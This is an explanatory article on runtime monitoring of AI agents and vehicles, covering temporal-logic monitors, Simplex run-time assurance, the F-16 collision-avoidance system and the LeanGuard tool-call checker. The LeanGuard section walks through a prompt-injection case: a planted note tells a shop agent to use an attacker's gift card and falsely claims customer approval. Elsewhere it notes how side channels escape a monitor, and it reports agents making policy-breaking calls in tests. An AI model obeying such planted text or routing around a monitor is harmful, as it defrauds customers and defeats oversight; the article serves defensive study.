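# Runtime checking of AI behaviour against intended purpose, boundaries and justifications

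## What is checked, and what can be known only while the system runs

Runtime checking compares what a computer system does, while it operates, with a statement of what it should do. Operating systems have long done this in a simple form, such as refusing to open a file for a user who lacks permission. Computer scientists have studied the general technique since about 2001 under the name runtime verification. It has become more important with AI agents, which are systems, mostly built around a large language model, that pursue a task by taking actions in several steps. An agent may issue refunds, edit software or write to customers, and its developers cannot list in advance everything it will do.

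*Monitoring AI Systems* (Onnes, 2022) describes the check as a comparison of observed with intended behaviour. In this account, people set the expectations, and the monitor applies them rather than deciding which outputs are good. Because the expectations can depend on context, the comparison has to happen while the system runs.

For an AI system, that standard can have three elements: an intended purpose, boundaries and justifications. The intended purpose is the use set by the system's maker, the organisation running it or a user's request. For example, a public library's agent might email members about overdue books so that the books come back. A boundary is a limit that holds whatever the purpose, such as a maximum of one email per member per day. A justification gives the grounds for an output or action in a form that someone else can test. Each of the library agent's emails must cite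 the loan record, with the title and due date, so that a librarian or the member can look up the loan.

The agent can fail on one element while meeting the other two. If it advertises the library's book sale to a member with an overdue novel, cites the loan, and sends nothing else that day, it meets the boundary and the justification but not the purpose. A second accurate reminder on the same afternoon crosses the boundary. A single reminder that cites no record lacks justification, even if the book is overdue.

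### Traces, monitors and verdicts

A machine cannot check any of this until someone writes a specification, which is a statement of purpose, boundary or required grounds precise enough to check behaviour against. Even for "once a day at most", someone must decide whether the day ends at midnight or 24 hours after the last email, whether a failed delivery counts, and whether two members who share an address are counted separately. Suppose the library uses calendar days and counts every attempted email, with a separate count for each member's account.

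The specification applies to a trace, the ordered record of events in one run of the system. One morning's trace might contain these events:

1. 09:14: the agent opens loan record 4417 (member 82, due 3 March, not returned).
2. 09:15: the agent emails member 82 and cites loan 4417.
3. 10:40: a reply arrives from member 82.
4. 10:41: the agent requests a second email to member 82.

The agent's own entries are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function such as "send email". A monitor is a component that reads the trace as it grows and reports whether the specification holds. Some monitors can also block, change or replace an action before it takes effect, which is called enforcement. A monitor that can't do this would record the second email after member 82 had received it. An enforcing monitor sits between the agent and the mail server, applies its set of rules (its policy)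 to the request at 10:41, and blocks the email before it is sent.

While a system is running, only a finite part of a possibly endless run has been observed, so it is often too early to say whether a rule holds. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore use three verdicts in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. The verdict is "violated" if no possible continuation of the run can satisfy the specification, "satisfied" if every continuation satisfies it, and "undecided" otherwise. They argue that a monitor with only two verdicts misleads its users because it does not distinguish "nothing has gone wrong so far" from "nothing can go wrong any more".

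Under this scheme, the library's rules differ in which verdicts they can reach. "No email about a loan until the agent has opened that loan's record" can be permanently satisfied or permanently violated. For loan 4417, it is satisfied at 09:14, and it would have been violated if the email had gone first. The daily limit for 3 March stays undecided until a second email goes out, which violates it, or midnight comes, which satisfies it. The same limit over all future days can be violated but never satisfied, because a breach is always possible on a later day. The rule "every question from a member eventually receives an answer" always stays undecided, because an unanswered question may still be answered and a new question may still arrive.

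Monitors of this sort need few computing resources. Bauer and colleagues generate them automatically from formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for describing the order of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Each monitor is a finite-state machine that reaches a verdict as soon as the observed events allow one. For a standard collection of real specifications, almost all the machines had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

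### What a monitor can enforce

Reporting a breach is easier than preventing one, and theorists have worked out fairly exactly which requirements a monitor can enforce. The central notion is the safety property. The word has a narrow technical sense here, with no reference to injury: a requirement is a safety property if every violation shows in a finite stretch of the trace, after which no later event can repair it. Write *P* for the set of acceptable traces, σ for any trace, and σ[..*i*] for its first *i* events. Then *P* is a safety property if

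σ ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃ *i* ∀ τ : σ[..*i*] τ ∉ *P*

In words, every unacceptable trace has a finite beginning that no continuation τ can make acceptable. The daily limit fits this definition because nothing that happens later can undo sending two emails on one day. The promise of an eventual answer does not fit, because it is a liveness property, meaning that any finite trace has some continuation that fulfils the requirement.

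*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor whose only power is to halt the system can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor observes a single run, so each run must meet or fail the requirement on its own. The monitor has no information about the future, so it must stop a run as soon as the trace becomes unacceptable, even if later events would have put things right, because the run might end there. Any rejection must also come after a finite number of steps. Requirements that meet all three conditions are safety properties.

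Schneider also showed how to build the monitor as a "security automaton" that runs in step with the system. For the daily limit, the automaton needs two states per member, "not written to today" and "written to today". An email to the member moves it from the first state to the second, and it returns to the first at midnight. The second state has no transition for another email, so if the agent attempts one, the monitor halts the agent. Several automata can run side by side and enforce all their rules at once, so the library can keep the citation rule separate from the daily limit.

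Some safety properties still cannot be enforced by halting the agent. "No member waits longer than 24 hours for an answer" is a safety property because a breach can be detected at the end of the 24th hour, but halting the agent does not stop the clock. Schneider points out that the same limit becomes enforceable if it counts execution steps instead of seconds. However, a halted agent takes no more steps, so it would comply with that rule even if the member never got an answer.

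A monitor that halts the library agent as soon as it starts would enforce the daily limit and the citation rule perfectly, but the agent would do no work. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) therefore holds monitors to two standards. Soundness requires that the monitor's output obey the specification, and transparency requires that the monitor preserve the meaning of runs that were already acceptable. For real checks, the miss rate, which is the share of unacceptable actions let through, measures departures from soundness. The false positive rate, which is the share of acceptable actions blocked, measures departures from transparency.

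Ligatti and colleagues' main result concerns monitors that can edit, which means they can suppress the system's actions and insert actions on its behalf. Schneider had regarded replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one as not materially different from halting. The gain that Ligatti and colleagues found comes from holding actions back and releasing them later. Suppose the library requires a log entry after each email. The trace breaks this rule from the time the email is sent until the entry is written, so a monitor that can only halt would have to forbid the email. An editing monitor can hold the email in an outbox, let the agent continue as if it had been sent, and release it together with the log entry when the agent writes the entry.

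This technique works for renewal properties, meaning that an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its initial segments are acceptable. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties, and some requirements that are neither. It excludes a rule such as "the agent eventually closes every enquiry it opens" if enquiries overlap, because at least one enquiry may always be open, and the monitor would then never reach a point where it could safely release what it holds.

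Email is their own example of the theory's practical limit. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, judge what the agent does with it, and then take the message back. Delaying a message can also cause problems, because a reminder held in the outbox overnight may reach someone who returned the book at closing time. In physical systems, where an action can be equally hard to withhold or undo, engineers often give the monitor a backup controller to switch to.

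### Before deployment, during operation, or neither

The library's questions fall into three groups according to when anyone can answer them.

| Group | Question about the library agent | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Do the rules contradict one another? | Logical analysis of the specification |
| Before deployment | Does the monitor stop every second email of the day? | Proof or thorough testing of the monitor |
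| Before deployment | Does every email pass through the monitor? | Inspection of the software and of the agent's access rights |
| Only at runtime | Is this book still overdue, and does the email cite the right loan? | The loan database at the moment of sending |
| Only at runtime | Does this member still consent to email? | The current consent record |
| Only at runtime | Has the agent already written to this member today? | The trace so far |
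| Only at runtime | Is the response to this unforeseen message acceptable? | A check of the proposed action itself |
| Not from one run | Does the agent treat members with the same loan record alike? | Comparison across runs, including runs that never took place |
| Not from one run | Will every question eventually get an answer? | No finite trace; a deadline changes the question |

Ordinary rules can contradict each other. Suppose one rule allows at most one email a day to each member, and another requires a separate email for each book on the day it falls due. The rules conflict when a member has two books due on the same day. An analyst can find the conflict without running the agent if someone has first translated the rules into logic, but the translation introduces errors of its own.

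A good deal can be proved about the monitor itself, according to *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026). Moon and Varshney represent the AI model as a procedure with no contents, which may return any action that the software's interface can express. They then prove that for every such action the surrounding software produces only effects that the policy allows. To do this, they show that an abstract model of the software obeys the policy and that each step of the concrete program matches a step of the abstract model, so the program also obeys the policy. They did this for PocketFlow, a minimalist framework for building agents, in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks the proof mechanically.

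The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it still holds if the model is replaced by a more capable or even a hostile one. For the library, this would mean that no sequence of model outputs can get a second email sent on the same day. The guarantee depends on a condition that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which requires every outward effect to pass through the verified interface. It also covers only properties that can be defined by actions, their arguments and the state of the system, which excludes truthfulness. The library could use such a proof to show that each email carries the number of an existing loan, but not that the sentences around the number are true.

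### Why testing and proof leave the second group standing

Even a perfect proof about the monitor is conditional. It establishes that if the trace shows an email to member 82 today, the monitor blocks the next one. When the engineers wrote the proof, they could not have known whether the trace would show such an email, whether the book would come back at noon, or whether the member would withdraw consent.

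More testing does reduce the number of untested inputs, but *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) shows how slowly. If a system runs for *n* hours without failure, and nobody knows anything else about it, the odds that it will run another *n* hours without failure are about even. Commercial aircraft need critical failure rates of about one in a billion hours, so testing alone would take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. A library can tolerate a much higher failure rate, but if it sends a thousand emails a day and wants no more than one in a million to be wrong, the same reasoning applies. It would need around a million flawless test emails, nearly three years' worth, and the test cases would have to match the real mixture of members, books and replies.

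This arithmetic does not limit aircraft makers in the same way, because they understand their designs. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that someone already 95% confident that a system has no faults can, after *n* hours without failure, expect roughly another 10*n* hours without failure. They consider the necessary understanding infeasible for most machine-learning components, whose behaviour comes from training and is hard to inspect in detail. For these components, they recommend checking that the required properties hold in the circumstances the system actually meets, which are far fewer than all those it could meet.

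An engineer can read a conventional program's responses in advance because they are fixed before it runs. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, observes that an agent instead composes its course of action after it receives a goal, from tools and information that it may only then discover. The plan for member 82, for example, does not exist until the agent makes it. Proving directly that the agent will respect a limit would require reasoning about every plan it might generate, which Foster thinks may be intractable, or achievable only vacuously. He proposes placing the important limits in a small trusted mechanism outside the agent, so that the proof is about the mechanism instead. Moon and Varshney verify this arrangement, which deliberately leaves the decision about each action to runtime.

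The system's surroundings also change. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes systems that operate in an "open context", an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to define the right behaviour under every condition. Certification of safety-critical systems has traditionally assumed a correct and complete specification before operation begins. That assumption fails even for an agent that sends library reminders. Suppose a woman answers a reminder by writing that her father, the borrower, died last week. The tests did not include that message, and quite possibly no rule covers it. A runtime check can at least catch the next automatic reminder if the specification requires the agent to stop writing whenever a reply falls outside the known types.

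### What one run cannot settle

Suppose the agent sends member 82 a stern email. Whether that was fair depends on what it writes to other members with the same loan history, and the trace for member 82 contains nothing about them. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave such requirements their name: a hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. With *T* for that set, equal treatment might read

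∀ *t*, *t*′ ∈ *T* : loans(*t*) = loans(*t*′) ⇒ emails(*t*) = emails(*t*′)

so that any two runs with the same loans lead to the same emails. (A language model that chooses its words partly at random would need a looser standard than identical text.) The main examples in Clarkson and Schneider come from confidentiality, where the question is whether what an ordinary user sees would have been different had a privileged user done something else. Average response time across all runs is another. A single slow answer is harmless if slow answers are rare, and one trace cannot show how rare they are.

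A monitor that stores earlier traces can catch unequal treatment if it happens to observe two comparable members. Testers can also create such pairs before deployment by changing only a surname. Both methods can expose unfairness but cannot rule it out, because the formula also covers pairs of runs that nobody has observed. A practical alternative, which Schneider had noted for confidentiality, is to enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one. If the agent never has access to surnames or home addresses, they cannot influence its emails, and a monitor can control access within each run. However, the agent then cannot greet anyone by name, and information that correlates with the hidden details can still influence its emails.

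A promise of an eventual answer concerns only one run, but a monitor still cannot check it, because that run has no last moment at which to judge the promise. In Schneider's example of a shop, a monitor can bar the seller from every action except delivery once a customer has paid, but the seller may stop and do nothing. A deadline makes the breach observable, which moves the question into the runtime group. As with the 24-hour rule, though, a monitor that can observe a missed deadline may be unable to prevent it.

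Part of the library's purpose, getting its books back, is open-ended in this way. No sequence of emails, however long, shows that the books will be returned. As a substitute, a monitor can check that each email is about a book that is overdue at the time.

### What the verdict rests on

Every verdict depends on the monitor's observations. Schneider requires that the monitor's input be correct and complete and that the system under observation be unable to alter the monitor's state. Completeness is hard to achieve because a rule about sending messages works only if the formal term "send" covers every way of sending one, and some of these may lie deep inside the system. The library agent might have a text-message tool, permission to create calendar invitations, or access to a "notify borrower" function in the catalogue that sends its own email. If the monitor observes only the mail server's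 main entry point, a member can receive more messages than the daily limit allows while the trace shows no violation.

The records can be wrong too. If a member drops a book into the return slot and nobody scans it, the agent sends a reminder that accurately cites the loan record. The reminder satisfies all three of the library's rules but falsely accuses the member. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about self-driving cars, where checking a planned manoeuvre does little good if the car's model of the road is wrong. A fail-closed monitor refuses an action when the evidence needed to judge it is missing or faulty. This protects members while the loan database is down, although it also blocks some reminders that should go out. It does not protect them when the database returns a wrong answer in a valid format.

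A monitor also cannot check whether its own specification is right. Rueß and Burton call the distance between the function people intend and the function they specify the "semantic gap". The rule "once a day at most" permits 365 emails a year about a single paperback, and a monitor that enforces it exactly will pass all of them. To find such gaps, Schneider advises deriving consequences from the formal rule, running it on invented scenarios or building a prototype, and then comparing the results with the informal requirement. A librarian still has to make that comparison and recognise that nobody wanted 365 emails.

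## Aircraft and vehicles: a simple controller takes over at the limit

When a monitor blocks one of the library agent's emails, nothing further happens. An aircraft or a car keeps moving after its monitor rejects a command, so the monitor needs a second source of commands. Control engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, in which the monitor switches outright from one controller to another. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its parts:

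1. The primary controller normally flies or drives. It may be a neural network, elaborate software or a person, and nobody has verified it to the standard that the task demands.
2. The backup controller does something simple, such as braking fully. Engineers can usually verify it because it has no other job.
3. The monitor tracks the state of the vehicle and checks for an approaching breach of the boundary.
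4. The decision logic passes on the primary controller's command or substitutes the backup's, and later decides when to hand control back.

### The recoverable set

A vehicle can be inside its boundary and already past saving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to work with a smaller set of states than the boundary allows. Write *A* for the allowed states, and φ(*t*; *x*) for the state that the vehicle reaches *t* seconds after state *x* if the backup controller is in charge throughout. The recoverable set is

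*R* = { *x* : φ(*t*; *x*) ∈ *A* for all *t* ≥ 0 }

which contains every state from which the backup can keep the vehicle within the boundary from then on.

At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the primary controller's command would produce. If that state is in *R*, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup takes over. A vehicle that starts in *R* therefore stays there, because every command the monitor lets through leads to another state in *R*, and the backup by definition keeps the vehicle in *R*. A monitor that switched only at the edge of *A* would usually switch too late for the vehicle to recover. This argument holds for any primary controller, so developers can replace the controller without verifying the rest again, much as Moon and Varshney's proof still holds when the language model changes.

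Engineers can check safety "for all *t*" without predicting forever. They find some states that are safe indefinitely, such as a car at rest or an aircraft circling at a safe height, and predict only until the backup reaches one of them. They can compute *R* in advance, which reduces the onboard computer's work but becomes intractable for complicated vehicles. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup during operation, which handles changing surroundings better, but the predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go. According to Hobbs and colleagues, simulation also makes an unverified backup usable, because the monitor checks each escape path the backup proposes and the vehicle can always follow the last one that passed.

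### A braking car

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, and its backup controller brakes fully. If *t* is the delay before the brakes take hold and *a* is the deceleration, the car needs a distance of

*d* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/2*a*

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car covers 10 metres during the delay and 33.3 metres while braking. The monitor must switch when the obstacle is 43.3 metres away. If its designers forgot the delay and set the switch at 33.3 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s. A monitor that checks ten times a second needs up to 2 metres more, because the car may cross the threshold just after a check.

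The switching distance is only as accurate as the assumed deceleration. On a wet road that allows 3 m/s², the car needs 76.7 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumed 6 m/s² would switch at 43.3 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Always assuming the wet-road figure would prevent that collision, but on a dry road the car would brake 33 metres too early. Passengers would see many of those interventions as false alarms.

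### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on F-16 fighters since late 2014. Lockheed Martin developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. It is meant to stop pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* quotes Air Force statistics that attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The pilot is the primary controller. The backup can only roll the wings level and pull up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. Throughout the flight, the system predicts the path of that manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It takes control when the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain.

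In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed the pilot to recover. The system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). That count may be old, since Lockheed Martin gives the same figures on a page that still refers to June 2019 as a future date. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions.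 The saves are strong evidence that the system works, because each time it pulled an aircraft out of a dive, but a miss rate would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent. Israel is now buying the system for its F-16s.

The developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. They put preventing collisions last because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision imminent, would probably make pilots do so, and they would then lose all its protection. To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would just scrape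 the ground. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so a recovery that starts inside this limit does not count as a nuisance.

The system also does not intervene during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, or whenever a subsystem it relies on has failed. A fail-closed monitor would instead block the action when such a subsystem failed. Blocking an email is harmless when the loan database is down, but an aircraft in flight cannot just stop. If the navigation unit is faulty, an automatic recovery might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the designers leave the pilot in control.

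### What the aviation standard asks

The standards organisation ASTM has turned the design into requirements, written mainly for unmanned aircraft. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, covers any function that lacks conventional aviation assurance, including machine learning. In its ground collision avoidance example, the standard classes the pilot as the "unassured function".

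Under the standard, a designer must set outer bounds for safe operation and a threshold that triggers recovery early enough to keep the aircraft within them. If the aircraft crosses the outer bounds, the assurance system has failed, whatever the primary controller did. The designer must also account for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery, as the braking calculation does with its half-second delay. Before the monitor uses any data from an unassured source, another component must check that the values are in range and consistent with one another.

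Another requirement is to calculate where the protection applies. If *M*₁, *M*₂, … are the operating conditions in which each monitor can detect trouble, and *B*₁, *B*₂, … those in which each backup can deal with it, the coverage is

(*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*B*₁ ∪ *B*₂ ∪ …)

The designer has to demonstrate both abilities before deployment and ensure that nobody relies on the system outside the overlap. ASTM leaves the acceptable false alarm rate to each aircraft's specification. It also recommends against using the method to make up for a badly designed primary controller.

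### Shields for learned controllers

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, and some of the errors would wreck a real vehicle. One remedy is to change the training objective so that the controller learns to avoid risk. The other is to apply run-time assurance during training, in which case researchers call it a shield. If the controller chooses from a short list of actions, a shield can test each one and remove those that would take the vehicle out of the recoverable set.

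Suppose the braking car has a learned controller that chooses an action every half-second, and the car is travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 44 metres ahead. For simplicity, the brakes now respond at once, so the half-second between decisions replaces the delay.

| Action for the next half-second | Speed afterwards | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 21 m/s | 33.8 m | 36.8 m | Blocks |
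| Hold speed | 20 m/s | 34.0 m | 33.3 m | Allows |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 17 m/s | 34.8 m | 24.1 m | Allows |

The controller can still choose between holding its speed and braking, and it can learn which is better. One metre closer to the obstacle, holding speed would also fail the test, leaving only braking.

Hobbs and colleagues simulated the same step-by-step test on a spacecraft, which cannot simply stop. The craft weighs 50 kilograms and has a maximum thrust of 0.5 newtons, so it needs about 100 seconds and 50 metres to slow by 1 m/s, ignoring orbital forces. It had to stay at least 500 metres from another spacecraft along each of two axes and slow down as it approached. Once a second for 2,400 seconds, the filter checked whether an optimisation program could still find a path from the next state to an orbit on which the craft could coast safely. If not, the filter rejected the command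 and the craft followed the backup's path. The primary controller in this simulation steered to a fixed point and did not have to learn anything. A learned controller would face the same test, because the filter checks only where each command leads.

### Leaving the conditions the vehicle was designed for

The road-vehicle counterpart of ASTM's coverage is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is meant to operate, such as motorways in dry weather. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a narrower domain is easier to assure, since driving on a freeway or in a traffic jam is simpler than driving on city streets. But the vehicle must then recognise when it has left the domain, and its makers must assure that recognition too.

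Some exits are easy to detect. A map and a satellite receiver can show that a car has left the motorway, and a clock can show that night has fallen. Others leave only indirect signs, such as disagreement between sensors. If the wheels slow down much faster than the car, the road is probably slippery, and the 43.3-metre threshold no longer applies. The car has to detect this before it needs to brake hard, because at 43 metres it may already be too close to stop on a slippery road.

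Bloomfield and Rushby describe two further signals. The first is a count of minor breaches. For example, a car might be required to stay at least one metre from pedestrians, a rule it can break without coming close to a collision. If one car breaks the rule unusually often, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the assumptions behind the design may be wrong. The second signal comes from perception software that constantly predicts its next sensor readings. A large error means that the surroundings are not behaving as the software's model predicts. For instance, if a car ahead suddenly vanishes, a white truck that is hard to see against the clouds may be blocking the view, and the vehicle can change lanes as a precaution.

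These signals matter because the domain can shift over time, as Rueß and Burton note, and a detector that tests only listed conditions will miss the change. Prediction errors may reveal it, but only if the change affects something the software predicts.

### The perception objection

The discussion so far has assumed that the monitor has an accurate distance to the obstacle. In a self-driving car, that distance often comes from the same machine-learned perception that made the primary controller hard to trust. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a path that hits them. A false radar reflection from a manhole cover can also make the car brake unnecessarily.

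This happened in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Its radar had registered her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and by the figures in the braking example a car needs only about 2.2 seconds. But the software switched back and forth between classifying her as a vehicle and as "other", then settled briefly on a bicycle, so it never worked out where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby say that newer cars combine their sensors in better ways, but nobody yet knows how to assure those methods.

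They accept the objection for any monitor that relies on learned perception, and they respond by reducing how much depends on that perception. Sometimes designers can avoid it altogether. A conventional navigation system can keep a drone within a permitted block of airspace, and a shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to recognise pedestrians. The F-16 system does not need learned perception either, because the ground does not move and the aircraft carries a map of it.

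For open roads, Bloomfield and Rushby propose several layers of protection. The innermost is a conventionally engineered emergency brake that can be assured. It acts abruptly, so a second AI system, with its own perception, tries to prevent situations in which the brake would have to act. This AI system can be simpler than the primary one because it need not tell a bicycle from a car and can treat everything as an obstacle with a generous box around it. That approach would have avoided the changes of category in the Arizona case. They also suggest several emergency systems for different conditions, such as radar with braking in dense traffic and cameras with speed control on highways, plus an assured detector to select the right one.

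Bloomfield and Rushby base the claim of safety on the emergency brake, so the second AI system only has to make emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable. They do not multiply the layers' failure rates together. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but some scenes are difficult for every system, and testing cannot establish independence at such low rates.

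This works well for hazards that a simple brake can detect and resolve, but many road hazards are not like that. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted accidents into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. For hazards the brake can't handle, the car still depends on perception that nobody can fully assure.

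### A measurable boundary and a known fallback

Even when the simple controller works, it keeps the vehicle within its boundaries but doesn't protect the purpose of the trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind concentrates on avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the trip achievable, with the required checkpoints still reachable and enough budget left.

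Run-time assurance works well in aircraft because the distance to the ground can be measured, and because pilots and engineers agree on what to do when it gets too small. Few AI systems have both advantages. Formal rules can give a software agent exact limits, such as one email a day, but much of what people expect of it has no unit of measurement. When the library agent drafts a reply to the woman whose father has died, nothing measures how close the draft is to being hurtful. The agent also has no reliably safe fallback, as an aircraft does in levelling its wings, because sending nothing may hurt her too.

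## Customer-service agents: each tool call checked against formal rules

An online shop's agent is easier to stop than an aircraft. If a monitor refuses a refund, no money moves, and the agent can ask the customer a question and try again. Many of the shop's limits are also exact, because its database shows who placed an order, whether it has arrived and how the customer paid. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that takes advantage of both facts. It compares every tool call with a policy before the call reaches the shop's software. The policy is written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

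### One exchange, from proposed call to verdict

In the running example, a customer wants to exchange an item for one with a different price. While handling the request, the agent reads a note that an attacker has planted in the data. The note contains an instruction to settle the price difference with the attacker's gift card and a claim that the customer has already approved it. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. An agent without a guard follows the instruction without asking the customer.

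With LeanGuard in place, the agent may still propose the same call, but the surrounding software intercepts it and does not assume that anything in it is true. A component called the adapter takes a snapshot of the shop's database, and a journal holds the earlier events of the conversation. LeanGuard checks the call using only the snapshot and the journal. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so the note cannot supply the missing approval.

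| Requirement | Source of the evidence | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has identified the customer | Journal | Met | Met |
| The order belongs to this customer | Database | Met | Met |
| The agent has read the order's status | Journal | Met | Met |
| The order has arrived | Database | Met | Met |
| The payment method is on the customer's account | Database | Not met | Met |
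| The customer has confirmed this exact exchange | Confirmation record | Not met | Met |

LeanGuard blocks the first call and can return the names of the failed rules with a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm". The customer then confirms on a screen that the agent does not control, and the corrected call passes. The confirmation can be used once, only for this order, these items and this payment method, and it expires if the relevant data change after the customer sees the details.

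LeanGuard also writes a journal entry before the tool runs. If the connection then fails and the agent tries again, the entry blocks a second exchange while nobody knows whether the first went through.

### The admission formula

A LeanGuard policy combines permits, requirements and prohibitions. A permit marks a class of calls as allowed in principle, a requirement adds a condition such as ownership of the order, and a prohibition blocks a call outright. Write *c* for the proposed call together with its evidence. LeanGuard then applies this formula:

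allow(*c*) ⇔ (∃ permit *p* : *p*(*c*)) ∧ (∀ requirement *r* : *r*(*c*)) ∧ (∀ prohibition *f* : ¬*f*(*c*)) ∧ no evaluation error

A tool call is allowed only if at least one permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the evaluation runs without error. Even a broad permit therefore cannot override an unmet requirement.

The condition about errors makes the evaluation fail-closed. Suppose a shop allows refunds only on orders that are not under dispute, and the database returns a record with no dispute field. A program might read the missing field as "not under dispute" and allow the refund. LeanGuard treats the missing field as an error and refuses the call.

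Many rules depend on earlier events, and Sankar and colleagues provide three operators for them:

- *Previous* holds if a condition was true at the preceding relevant event.
- *Once* holds if a matching event has occurred at some earlier time, such as the agent reading the order's status.
- *Since* holds if a condition has been true continuously from some earlier event until now. For example, the customer has not withdrawn an approval since giving it.

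A policy can restrict each operator to a time window, or to events that concern the same customer, conversation or order. Without the second restriction, reading the status of one order could satisfy the rule for another.

All three operators refer only to past events, and at the time of a call the journal already shows whether those events occurred. LeanGuard therefore avoids the "undecided" verdict that Bauer and colleagues needed for unfinished runs. However, rules built from these operators cannot require a later event, such as a message to the customer after a refund.

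### What the proof covers

The program that evaluates the formula could contain a mistake, for instance in how it handles time windows. To rule this out, Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of the rules separately, in a Lean library for linear temporal logic, and prove that the program's answer matches that meaning for every possible history. The library's operators refer to later events, so the researchers list the journal with the newest event first. Moving forwards along the list then means moving back in time, so "once" becomes "eventually" and "since" becomes "until". Lean checks these proofs when engineers build the policy, so no individual call needs a new proof.

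The evaluator's correctness is therefore established before deployment. At each tool call, LeanGuard looks up the state of the shop to determine whether the order has arrived and whether the customer has confirmed.

The soundness theorem shows that any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the formal policy on the evidence supplied. The agent therefore cannot cause a change the policy denies, as long as the evidence is accurate and every consequential call passes through the monitor. The theorem does not establish either condition. It also does not show that the rules express what the shop wants, or that a confirmation record matches what the customer said. Moon and Varshney's proof about PocketFlow likewise assumes that the policy, proof checker and compiler are correct.

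### Tests with simulated customers

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the test that Sankar and colleagues used. An agent serves customers of a shop, an airline or a telephone company under a written policy, and a second language model plays the customer. In the telephone tasks, the customer can also act, for example by switching off airplane mode, so the agent has to guide them. The score depends mainly on whether the databases end up in the right state.

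Sankar and colleagues ran 278 of these tasks with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They formalised the parts of the written policies that a monitor can enforce on tool calls as 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. A language model drafted the rules, a step known as autoformalisation, and people reviewed and corrected them. The rules then stayed the same throughout, whereas some other systems write a policy for each request.

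Without the guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that changed data and broke the formal rules, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. Of these calls, 17 skipped a required earlier step, 14 did not fit the current state of the data and three broke an outright limit in the policy (one call fits two categories). The true number may be higher, because the researchers could not check consent when they replayed the conversations. With the guard, the agents executed no forbidden calls, because LeanGuard is designed to pass on only the calls that its rules allow. The results on the guard's drawbacks are therefore more informative.

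The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 68.9% when LeanGuard reported only that a call had not run, and 70.9% when it also named the failed rule and gave a hint. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% could be chance (*p* = 0.21), but the effect varied by type of task. With the rule and hint, success rose by about 2.5 percentage points in both the airline and telephone tasks but fell by 7.9 points in the retail tasks, where all five models did worse. Retail success also fell, from 86.9% to 75.0%, in a further test in which one model attempted each task four times.

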